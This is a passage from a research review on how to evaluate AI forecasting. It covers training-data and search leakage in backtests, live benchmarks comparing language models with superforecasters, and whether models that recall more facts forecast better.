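A simple precaution is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010, asked for GDP growth in each quarter, and counted how often the answer fell on the correct side of 2.5%. When the restriction appeared only in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message), the model was right 97.6% of the time up to 2010 and 98.0% of the time afterwards. When the user's message repeated the restriction, the model declined to answer for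 38 of the 51 later quarters and was right on 69% of the other 13. Repeating the restriction appeared to improve compliance, but the researchers could not tell whether the model had stopped using what it remembered.

Another precaution is to hide names and dates. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed them, along with places and numbers, from the statements chief executives make when presenting results to investors. GPT-4o still identified the company in every statement from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and it identified 66% of large companies and 31% of small ones. One statement from the furniture maker Ethan Allen contained little beyond generic remarks about shipments, backlogs and a change in tax law, yet the model named the company, the quarter and the year.

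Companies were much harder to identify from single headlines with the names removed. GPT-4o identified the company behind 7.5% of headlines about the largest firms, compared with 1.4% expected from random guessing. But heavy masking can also remove information that a good forecaster would need, so a poor forecast from masked text is hard to interpret.

### Subtracting recall from a forecast

Instead of trying to suppress a model's memory, a researcher can measure it and subtract it. *Recall Residualisation* proposes a method for public data series such as market returns, economic indicators and climate records. For monthly data it works like this:

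1. Ask the model to forecast each month's value, as in an ordinary backtest. Call the forecast f.
2. Ask the same model directly what the value was in that month. Call this recalled value m.
3. Fit the straight line that best predicts the forecasts from the recalled values: f = a + bm + e.
4. Keep the residual e, which is the part of each forecast that the line cannot account for.
5. Calculate the correlation between the residuals and the true values.

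The study applied this to five leading language models and four datasets. Before the subtraction, forecasts had correlations of up to 0.93 with the true values. Afterwards, no correlation was stronger than 0.17. In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, at least 97% of the apparent skill was attributed to recall. On the same months, specialized forecasting models given only past numbers did about as well as a simple formula based on the previous value. If the series were that hard to predict, foresight could not plausibly explain a correlation of 0.93.

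This method can miss real forecasting skill. If a model remembers every value perfectly, m equals the truth. The residuals of a fitted line are always uncorrelated with the variable used to fit it, so the final correlation is zero however well the model can forecast. A low result therefore shows that the backtest contains no evidence of skill beyond recall, but the model may still have skill. The method can also mistake memory for foresight, because if a model remembers more than it states when asked directly, some of that memory stays in the residual.

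### Accuracy on either side of the cutoff

A more direct check is to drop every question the model could have read about. In *WORLDREASONER*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) gave models 120 questions about recent events and let them use only stored knowledge. GPT-5.4 answered 69.2% correctly, but its accuracy was 52.7% on the 55 questions left after the researchers removed those that had opened before its August 2025 cutoff. These figures imply that it got about 83% of the 65 removed questions right.

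Some of this gap may have other causes, since the later questions may have been harder and 55 is a small sample. But GPT-4o, whose cutoff came before almost all the questions opened, scored 53% with or without the filter. GPT-5.4 looked like a far better forecaster than GPT-4o on the full set, but the two scored about the same on questions that their training data could not have covered, although those sets of questions differed.

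Some forecasting skill remains after such checks. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) examined forecasts of whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. The models recognized most of the trials and recalled many of the outcomes. On outcomes dated after the training cutoffs, the best model still had an AUC of about 0.72. In other words, it would give a randomly chosen completed trial a higher probability than a randomly chosen uncompleted one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

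Larger models are more exposed to contamination because they memorize more. *NumLeak* found that the US stock market returns top-tier models recalled had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 with the true returns, and that smaller models recalled them less well. A backtest that compares models of different sizes can therefore favor the larger ones even if size adds no foresight, making it look as though knowing more facts improves forecasts.

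*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) shows how this could mislead an investor. In a simulation, models traded the shares of five big technology companies during six months of 2021, which their training data covered, and during the second half of 2024, which it mostly did not. Benhenda also tested Pitinf, a family of commercial models designed to contain no information from after January 2020. The table gives each return minus the return from buying and holding the shares, in percentage points.

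| Trader | April–September 2021 | July–December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | +13.8 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | +19.3 | +4.0 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 |
| Pitinf-Small | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Pitinf-Medium | +2.4 | +3.3 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 |
| Buying recent winners (a simple rule) | +8.0 | +5.8 |

The ordinary models' large gains in 2021 mostly vanished in 2024, while the Pitinf models did about equally well in both periods. Larger Pitinf models did better than smaller ones, which suggests that size can help even when a model cannot remember the outcomes. Five stocks and two half-years are too few to establish any of this firmly. The simple rule did about as well as the best Pitinf model.

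### Leaks through search and through the questions

A model with no memory of an outcome can still find it online. Backtests that allow retrieval usually set the search engine to return only pages from before the forecast date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this safeguard on 393 settled questions. Google's date filter let through at least one page that directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo's did so for 55%.

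The leaks happened in several ways. A database of missile launches first published in 2017 had been updated through 2023. The text of a 2016 article about North Korean missiles leaked nothing, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. One page gave its last update as 2020 but described Finland joining NATO in 2023. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which revealed that there had been none by 2024.

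El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect of leaked answers on 93 questions for which the search had returned a page revealing the answer. When a model saw only pages without leaks, its Brier score was 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. The score improved to 0.108 when the model saw the pages that leaked most.

Search results can leak hints about later events even after pages containing later facts are removed, because today's search engines also rank old pages by what has since become important. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic.

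The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine a 2025 backtest with a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a forecaster who knows the question has already been settled can deduce that the answer is no. In one published data set, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for similar reasons. Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports have a related flaw, since newspapers mostly report things that happened. On one set of such yes/no questions, even weak classifiers got more than 80% right by exploiting such patterns.

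Filtering search results by their content reduces leakage but also removes some legitimate information. In *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a separate model inspected each search result and discarded those containing information from after the forecast date. Across four models, scores on a 100-point scale were 41 to 45 without retrieval, 56 to 61 with filtered results, and 72 to 73 with date restrictions alone. Compared with date restrictions alone, the filter lowered scores by 13 to 16 points, more than the 11 points that separated the best and worst of the 27 model configurations in the main test. Contamination doesn't explain the whole drop, because the filter kept only 40–43% of the results and discarded some legitimate ones, such as published schedules of future events. In a check of 10,000 results that had passed the filter, 1.37% still contained information from after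 the forecast date. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports a similar rate, 1.5%, after four layers of protection.

### What the remedies cost

The safest test uses questions about events that have not been settled yet, because a model cannot remember or look up an answer that does not exist. ForecastBench, for example, keeps adding such questions. These tests are slow, since a question about an event a year away takes a year to score. Researchers also cannot repeat them under the same conditions, because the news and search results will have changed.

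A quicker option is to use already settled questions about events after a model's training cutoff, but stated cutoffs are unreliable. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when the American and Chinese presidents had met that year, and its answer did not identify a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, November 15. That may have been a guess, since October newspapers had discussed a November visit. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release.

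Either precaution leaves few questions for testing a new model. Claude Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026, so by early December only about three months of events were certain to be new to it. Small samples allow only weak conclusions. Lopez-Lira and colleagues had 17 monthly observations for several indicators after GPT-4o's cutoff. With a sample of that size, a measured accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 23 percentage points. The researchers therefore object to studies that rely mainly on old data and add a few recent months as reassurance.

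Researchers can also train a model only on text from before a chosen cutoff date, which comes closest to building the missing model in the inflation example. They can then test it on decades of history, as long as the training text is dated correctly. But each new cutoff date requires another model, and Crane and colleagues note that the research models of this kind are much smaller and less capable than commercial ones. A poor forecast from a small model trained on old text is therefore weak evidence of what a leading model could do. Pitinf-Large, which has more than 500 billion parameters, is an attempt to close that gap, but it is proprietary.

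Researchers can keep outcomes out of a model's search results by saving pages before the outcomes are known and letting the model search only those. Later tests can then use the same evidence. Chi and colleagues built such a frozen collection from 14,141 articles and hid everything dated after the simulated forecast date. These collections cover far less than the open web, and a modern search tool may still rank their pages using information from after the forecast date. Paleka and colleagues suggest simple word matching or older ranking models instead, although these may find much less useful material. Freezing the documents also doesn't stop a model from recalling outcomes it saw in training. Once a new model's training data covers the outcomes, researchers need new questions and a new set of pages.

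## How well do language models forecast in live tests?

Two live benchmarks compare AI systems with elite human forecasters, using only questions that are still open when the forecasts are made. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, and the forecasting platform Metaculus runs a series of tournaments called FutureEval. In mid-2025 the humans were clearly ahead in both. By the end of 2026, statistical tests found no reliable difference between the two groups in either benchmark, at least on questions that resolve within weeks or months.

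### How ForecastBench works

Every two weeks the institute releases 500 yes/no questions. Half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. A program generates the other half, the "dataset questions", by filling in templates from economic, financial, conflict and other data. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before December 27, 2025 than its recent average. The two halves count equally toward the overall score.

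*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) describes two leaderboards. On the baseline board, models work alone, without search or other tools. On the tournament board, entrants may use any method, including search, several models or extra training. The institute's prompts for market questions there also include a recent market price.

Forecasters on these boards have answered different questions. The superforecasters took part once, in July 2024, and answered none of the same questions as recent models. Someone who gets easier questions will have a better Brier score without being more skilled, so the institute adjusts for difficulty. For a market question on the tournament board, it subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute models each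 score as the forecaster's skill plus the question's difficulty and estimates both from everyone's results. The superforecasters can be compared with newer entrants because some models answered questions in several rounds.

Since March 2026 the institute has reported the result on a new scale, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, call the Brier Index:

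Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

On the index, perfect foresight scores 100% and always answering 50% scores 50%. A forecaster who said 51% for everything that happened and 49% for everything that didn't would be on the right side every time but score only 51%, so the index is not the share of questions a forecaster got right. Kučinskas and colleagues say that forecasters score best on the index, as on the Brier score, when they state what they believe. This is not strictly true for a single question, where the index depends on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, but the distortion is negligible over hundreds of questions.

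The superforecasters' result shows how the adjustment works. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's public data, reports that their Brier score on the 57 market questions resolved so far was 0.0830, while the market scored 0.1003. The institute adds the difference, −0.0173, to the average difficulty of all market questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. The adjusted score is 0.0596, or 75.6% on the index.

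The index changes over time because the average difficulty changes as questions resolve. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3% in April 2026 to 75.6% in August, although none of their forecasts had changed. Comparing two entries on the same day is therefore valid, but comparing an index from April with one from August is not very informative.

### The gap from October 2025 to July 2026

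In October 2025, the best model on the tournament leaderboard was GPT-4.5, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). A forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. GPT-4.5's score was 60% lower than that, and the superforecasters' was 68% lower. The older GPT-4 scored 0.131. The median forecast from members of the public had dropped to 22nd on the leaderboard, from second a year earlier.

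That month the institute opened the board to outside teams. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports that by January 2026 entries from xAI and the forecasting company Cassi were tied for second place, 0.017 behind the superforecasters. In March the same two entries had an index of 67.9%, compared with 70.6% for the superforecasters.

Predictions of when AI would catch up varied considerably. In January, the institute's straight-line extrapolation gave a date of November 2026, and in March it gave May 2027. In a survey published in February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, and the median expert by 2030.

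AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The p-value for the hypothesis of equal accuracy was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also became the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

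The DeepMind system's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', but this does not show that the two were equal. If they were, chance alone would produce a shortfall this large about one time in seven (p = 0.14). A small real gap could easily produce the same result. The institute concluded that the results fit parity better than they fit AI superiority, and warned that its comparison with 2024 forecasts grows less reliable with time.

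It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to be out yet. On November 19, the blogger Scott Alexander still cited the July announcement when he wrote that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions (Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*).

### Metaculus's tournaments

FutureEval compares people and AI systems directly, because both answer the same questions in the same season. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the tournament of January to April 2026, which had 173 "bots" (automated forecasting systems) and 297 scored questions. Ten professionals, whom Metaculus chose for their records on its site, answered 99 of the questions. Some questions were yes/no, some were multiple-choice, and some were numerical, such as the average American petrol price in April.

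The professionals had three days per question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots forecast in the final hour and a half and could not see what the professionals had said. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using only the questions the professionals did not answer, so that no bot could make the team through luck on the shared questions. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes/no questions.

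The head-to-head score for a question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professional team's probability)

where both probabilities are those given to the outcome that occurred. If the professionals gave it 80% and the bots 72%, the bots score −10.5. Zero means a tie. The logarithm punishes misplaced certainty far more than the Brier score does: a team that gave 1% to something that happened, when its opponents gave 10%, loses 230 points on that question.

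Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on December 1, brings the series up to date.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Evidence of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Professionals ahead (95% interval −21.8 to −0.7) |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | Unclear (−18.8 to 1.0) |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Professionals ahead (−28.3 to −7.0) |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Professionals ahead (−28.6 to −11.4) |
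| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | Unclear (−4.9 to 2.4; one-sided p = 0.247) |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Unclear (two-sided p = 0.935) |

For the first four seasons, the bots did not visibly gain on the professionals. In spring 2025, the probability they gave the actual outcome was, on a geometric average, about 82% of the probability the professionals gave it. By spring 2026, the figure was about 99%. The change between spring and summer 2026 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784). The summer result's p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either side could have a modest lead.

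Individual professionals have kept more of an advantage over bots. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot. In summer, only four did, and professionals took six of the top ten places. These rankings are less reliable than the team comparison because luck will misplace some of the many entrants. The professionals could also draw on one another's work, so their individual scores partly reflect teamwork.

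Combining bots helps up to a point. In spring the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten scored about −2. Larger teams did worse. In summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten, because weak forecasters made the combined forecast worse.

Bots have done slightly better in another Metaculus contest, the Metaculus Cup. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that the Cup ranks people and AI systems on one leaderboard, using about fifty questions each season. That is a small sample for ranking forecasters. A system from the company Preseen finished third in the spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 a bot was leading the summer contest and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had argued a year earlier that language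 models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close.

### Is the human baseline fair?

Much of the criticism of ForecastBench comes from Good Judgment, which sells predictions by superforecasters and so has a commercial interest in them outperforming language models. Its objections still deserve an answer on their merits.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published eight days after the July announcement, criticizes the institute for comparing constantly improving models with a single human session in 2024. The superforecasters worked mostly alone, with little chance to update their forecasts. An earlier Good Judgment post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, says they had to answer many questions under severe time pressure. About eight superforecasters answered each question, whereas even a basic Good Judgment commission would use sixteen or more.

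The complaint about working conditions is a good one. In the Good Judgment Project's data, updating was the best predictor of accuracy and teamwork was among the better ones, so superforecasters can probably do better than they did in the 2024 session. The age of the forecasts matters less in itself, because on market questions the institute compares each person's forecast with the market's on the same question, and that comparison stays valid over time. But the link between old and new questions weakens, and it was based on only 57 resolved market questions to begin with.

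Much of this criticism does not apply to FutureEval, because its professionals forecast alongside the bots and have time to think and colleagues to consult. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as reporting that professionals had won every contest "by a large margin", but the spring results Metaculus published in September no longer support that description. These professionals are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, and the company says it has not found language models to match its superforecasters in its own client work, though it calls the sample small.

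Some superforecasters raised a different worry in the February survey, which Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* summarizes. AI teams can enter new systems every two weeks, so eventually one will pass the human score by luck. This is a fairly strong objection to Cassi's lead on market questions, because any of hundreds of entries could have been the first to pass that score. It is a much weaker objection to the FutureEval result, because Metaculus chose the team using other questions.

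### Copying the market

A forecaster who repeats market prices will look skilled, because those prices are usually accurate. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 was doing nearly this. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment objected in July that nobody had checked whether the newer leading models were doing the same.

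Dominus used 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions to check how well an entrant could score by copying market prices. Copying every price shown in the prompt would have given an index of 70.9% in August 2026, and 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard scored no better. The superforecasters scored 75.6% and Cassi's best system scored 76.6%. Copying fresh prices on the due date would have given 72.3%, so copying alone cannot explain Cassi's score.

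It is less certain that Cassi's system beats the market. Dominus tested 527 entries against the due-date price and found that 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) did significantly better only without the correction. Dominus defends leaving it out for these two because others had singled them out beforehand. That seems right for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's reference point from the start. But the institute singled out Cassi's system because it had already done well on many of the same questions, and the correction is meant to account for that kind of selection.

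The superforecasters saw the market prices too, and used them. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." So the market questions tested who could improve on a price that everyone had.

The prices matter most for models working alone. The institute ran its own models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without, and gave them no access to news either time. Dominus found that their median index was 68.1% with the price and 51.5% without it. Despite their broad knowledge, the models without the price did little better than someone who always says 50%. The 51.5% figure pools many runs, however, and Bastani and colleagues found that models without prices were improving quickly, by 0.036 Brier points a year.

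Good Judgment also points to a *Financial Times* test of an AI system on US interest rate decisions since November 2024. By Good Judgment's account, the system only matched the market, and its written reasoning included the statement that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". The superforecasters beat the market. The test was a backtest, although the newspaper took precautions against leakage. It reasonably illustrates how a system that relies on market prices repeats the market's mistakes, but the Federal Reserve makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, so the sample is too small to show whether the system or the superforecasters are better.

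### Short horizons and tidy data

ForecastBench has questions about events up to ten years away, but its results so far come disproportionately from short-term questions. Good Judgment also says that many market questions are "dataset questions in market clothing". For example, to forecast whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, a forecaster mainly needs temperature records and some arithmetic.

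The institute accepts part of this. It says language models may have an advantage on dataset questions, which require looking up a lot of data and working out base rates, so it considers market questions the better test of human-like skill. Giving the two halves equal weight keeps the more numerous dataset results from outweighing the market results, but it doesn't address the problem of easy market questions. Dominus found that about half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100% before anyone made a forecast, so the likely answer was already clear.

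FutureEval has more varied questions but the same short horizon, since each season's questions resolve within a few months. Nobody has yet shown how AI systems compare with people on live questions about events several years away, because neither benchmark is old enough. Tetlock's experts often struggled with such questions, so we shouldn't assume people would do better than AI systems on them.

### What the leading systems are made of

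The entries that match elite forecasters are language models surrounded by a good deal of other software, often called a scaffold. Bastani and colleagues described Cassi's system in January 2026:

1. A language model breaks the question into smaller questions and writes search queries for them.
2. A search service retrieves current material, and the system filters out what is irrelevant or old.
3. Several models make forecasts from that material. At the time they were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.
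4. Another model examines their reasoning and produces a single forecast.
5. If the question comes from a prediction platform and the forecast is far from the market price, a model reviews the forecast and may change it.

The last step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01, when the gap to the superforecasters was 0.017. Cassi has since refined how the system gathers and organizes information, but the overall design is similar. So its success reflects current news, other forecasters' judgment and the averaging of several forecasts, as well as any facts stored in its models' parameters.

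A system with search and aggregation does not always need a more elaborate design to forecast well. The xAI entry that tied with Cassi's in January gave one model the question, web search, search of posts on X and a tool for running code, then averaged eight forecasts.

Scaffolds seem to be growing more valuable. Metaculus enters simple bots of its own, which search the news, run a fixed prompt five times and combine the answers. The best of them came second out of 96 in spring 2025 but 18th out of 173 a year later. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that a good scaffold helps about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models, but warns that a scaffold cannot lift a weak model to the top. Alexander similarly estimated in November that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialized systems.

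One FutureEval comparison comes closer to holding stored knowledge fixed. Metaculus entered eight models at two settings each, standard and higher reasoning, with the same prompt. All eight scored better at the higher setting. The chance of that would be 1 in 256 if the setting made no difference and the pairs were independent, though they were not fully independent because all the models answered the same questions. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points at the higher setting and 4.6 at the standard one, on a scale where zero is the average of Metaculus's own bots. The extra reasoning could not have added facts to a model's parameters, but it may have helped the model recall more of what it had stored.

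## Do the models that recall most facts forecast best?

Metaculus's models forecast better when they reasoned for longer. Most researchers have tested whether more stored knowledge also helps by comparing different models. A few have measured whether the models that remember past events better also forecast better.

### General capability and forecasting

More capable models tend to forecast better. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) compared models' Brier scores with two measures of general capability. These were the score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and the logarithm of the computation used in training. The correlations with the Brier score were −0.68 and −0.67 respectively, so more capable models had lower (better) scores. In the fitted lines, the Brier score improved by about 0.03 for every 100 Arena points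 or every tenfold increase in computation. Superforecasters' lead over the best model at the time was also about 0.03.

More than half of the differences between models were unrelated to either measure. The best-scoring models also had the human crowd's forecasts in their prompts for market questions, so the correlations partly reflect how sensibly a model uses a forecast it is given.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), a later project from the same institute, asked 30 models 4,655 yes/no questions about computer-run games of Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations build cities, develop technology and fight. Because the questions are not about the real world, models can't find the answers in news articles or recall them from past events. The model reads a report on one game after 60 turns, then predicts, for example, whether a civilization's treasury will exceed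 a certain amount 30 to 210 turns later.

The ranking of models on these questions still had a correlation of 0.48 with their ranking on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and 0.43 with their ranking on ForecastBench's dataset questions. Some of what makes a model good at forecasting real events therefore seems to carry over to a world it has no facts about. But general knowledge may help, since Freeciv closely resembles the popular Civilization games and a model may know how such games usually develop.

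The task was hard even for good models. The nine models that Lee and colleagues examined more closely had Brier scores from 0.220 (GPT-5.1) to 0.313 (Gemini 2.5 Flash), while always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. All nine answered questions about the current state of the game almost perfectly, so they had understood the reports.

*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) found that more capable models were worse at forecasting some fast-growing quantities. Where capability does help, these correlations cannot show whether the improvement comes from knowledge, reasoning, or differences in how developers train models to answer questions.

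Training in following instructions can make a large difference to forecasting scores, at least in some older models. In *Introducing FORECAST*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) tested 13 small models on questions from Metaculus. OLMo-7B got 21% of the yes/no questions right, while a version with this extra training got 65%. The two had the same knowledge cutoff and presumably knew nearly the same facts. Random guessing would get about half right, so the first version's 21% probably reflects a habit of giving one answer rather than a lack of knowledge.

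Later training data did not reliably help these models either. GPT-2 XL got 67% right and LLaMA-7B 57%, although LLaMA's training data extended almost five years later. The two models answered different numbers of questions, however, and all 13 models are far too weak for us to infer much about current ones.

### Knowing facts and knowing one's limits

A direct comparison needs a measure of factual recall. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. Their company, Artificial Analysis, tests AI models independently and reports three results for each:

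- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives a wrong answer, when it could have admitted that it didn't know.
- The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer costs nothing.

The three are linked, because the share of wrong answers is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions the model failed to get right:

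Net score = 100 × [accuracy − hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)]

The model that recalls the most facts does not have the best net score. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, at 68%, with a net score of 46. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. The scoring formula implies that, out of 100 questions, Fable would get 68 right and 22 wrong, a hallucination rate of about 69%. Carbon would get about 59 right and 4 or 5 wrong, leaving the rest unanswered or partly answered. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

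A developer can also change how often a model guesses without much change in how many facts it recalls. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by only four percentage points.

Recognizing gaps in knowledge may matter as much for forecasting as recalling facts. A forecasting test does not usually let a model decline to answer, but a model that detects a gap can keep its forecast close to the base rate. A model that fills the gap with an invented precedent will move away from the base rate for no good reason. It is therefore plausible that models with low hallucination rates forecast better than equally knowledgeable models that guess, but a factual quiz cannot establish this. Declining to answer a factual question is also a different skill from judging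 how uncertain a future event is.

### Recall and forecasting side by side

Few models appear in both a recall test and a forecasting study from about the same time, but three do for spring 2026. The net scores below come from Artificial Analysis' April *AA-Omniscience* rankings. The other two columns come from Bhaskara and colleagues, who tested models' recall of past questions on the prediction market Polymarket and asked for forecasts on questions that were still open. Because the open questions had no outcomes yet, the last column gives the average squared difference between the model's probability and the market's.

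| Model | AA-Omniscience net score | Grade for recalled events (0 to 1) | Squared distance from market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33 | 0.94 | 0.079 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 0.91 | 0.072 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.066 |

On both measures of recall, the model that recalled the most facts made the forecasts furthest from the market. This does not show that knowledge hurts forecasting. Three models can be ranked in six orders, so chance alone would make the rankings by recall and by closeness to the market match exactly or reverse exactly one time in three. A model can also be more accurate than the market it disagrees with.

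The ranking also depends on how recall is measured. GPT-5.5 had the lowest net score because it guessed so much, but it had the highest accuracy on the quiz, at 57%. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis had put Gemini 3.1 Pro at 55%. In Bhaskara and colleagues' data, GPT-5.5 claimed to remember a past market most often, and it was wrong somewhat more often than the other models when it did. GPT-5.5 therefore came first if recall means giving the most right answers, but last if it means being right when claiming to remember. It was also closest to the market.

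Comparing an earlier pair of models gives no clearer answer. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Grok 4 first and GPT-5 second for accuracy on its quiz. On Prophet Arena, the live benchmark that Yang and colleagues built on Kalshi markets, GPT-5 was slightly ahead of Grok 4, but the margins of error overlapped. Even with four models, a correlation would have to be stronger than 0.95 to be statistically significant by the usual test. Settling the question this way would take dozens of models, and they would still differ in much more than recall.

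### Prophet Arena

Yang and colleagues designed Prophet Arena to give every model the same news and market prices, so differences in accuracy should come from what the models already know and how they reason. The benchmark adds 20 new Kalshi events each day, and a single search system based on GPT-4o collects the news about each one.

Each model forecasts an event several times, making each new forecast halfway between the previous one and the closing time. The researchers left out forecasts from the last three hours, when fast access to news matters more than judgment. They scored 1,367 events that had resolved by October 11, 2025. About 76% of these concerned sports, 8% entertainment and 7% politics. The table compares five of the 23 models with the market. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

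| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Market prices | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 |

The margins of error on the Brier scores are 0.005 to 0.008, so GPT-5 and the market were effectively tied. Claude Sonnet 4 had a lower calibration error than the market but a slightly worse Brier score, which suggests the market was better at separating likely events from unlikely ones. The models were given the market prices, so a model could have matched the market without any knowledge of the events.

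Betting is a harder test because it rewards only improvements on the market price. Someone who bet $1 on every market, always on the side that was underpriced according to GPT-5's forecast, would have gotten back 94 cents on average. Bets based on the other four models in the table would have returned about 80 to 91 cents.

Several leading models beat the market when an event was still far off, but the market did better close to the end. Yang and colleagues suggest that broad prior knowledge helps models at long range and that traders react faster to breaking news. Early prices may also be easier to beat because fewer people trade in a new market. The researchers did not test either explanation by changing what the models knew.

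They tested the models' memories on 100 Kalshi events from before each model's cutoff. The models recalled entertainment best and did poorly on weather and politics, partly because of what the questions covered. A weather question might ask for Miami's highest temperature on a particular day, which few texts mention. American regulators restricted Kalshi's election markets in 2023, so its political questions were mostly about numbers such as the president's approval rating on a given date. The models' reports of what they recalled also varied in reliability. GPT-5 was right about every economic and political event it reported recalling, whereas Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash often reported false memories.

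Yang and colleagues did not connect these results to the forecasts, and they call the effect of faulty recall on forecasting an open question. Their comparison of forecasts with and without news and market prices is closer to a causal test, because each model faced the same events with different information. Current information improved forecasts on average. But each model's stored knowledge was the same in every condition, so the comparison cannot show how much that knowledge contributed.

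News also helped more in politics than in sports or entertainment, and in some cases it made forecasts worse. Perhaps news adds less about entertainment because models already remember that subject well. The researchers' own explanation is that political events are open to several interpretations, so a range of sources is more useful.

### Memories of similar events

Bhaskara and colleagues set out to answer the question that Yang and colleagues had left open. They tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models (Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) as follows:

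1. They asked each model whether it remembered how 1,300 Polymarket questions from 2023 and 2024 had turned out, and what details it could recall.
2. They graded each memory 1 if the outcome and details were right, 0.5 if the outcome was right but some details were wrong, and 0 if the outcome was wrong.
3. For each question that a model had to predict, they found the ten past questions with the most similar wording and averaged the model's grades on them. They left out questions about the same event.
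4. They checked whether a model predicted better where this average was higher, after allowing for the fact that some models are better overall and some questions are harder.

This design is better than comparing overall scores. GPT-5.5 may recall facts about elections better than facts about commodity prices, for example, while the reverse is true of another model. If recall helps forecasting, each model should forecast better than usual on the subjects it recalls well.

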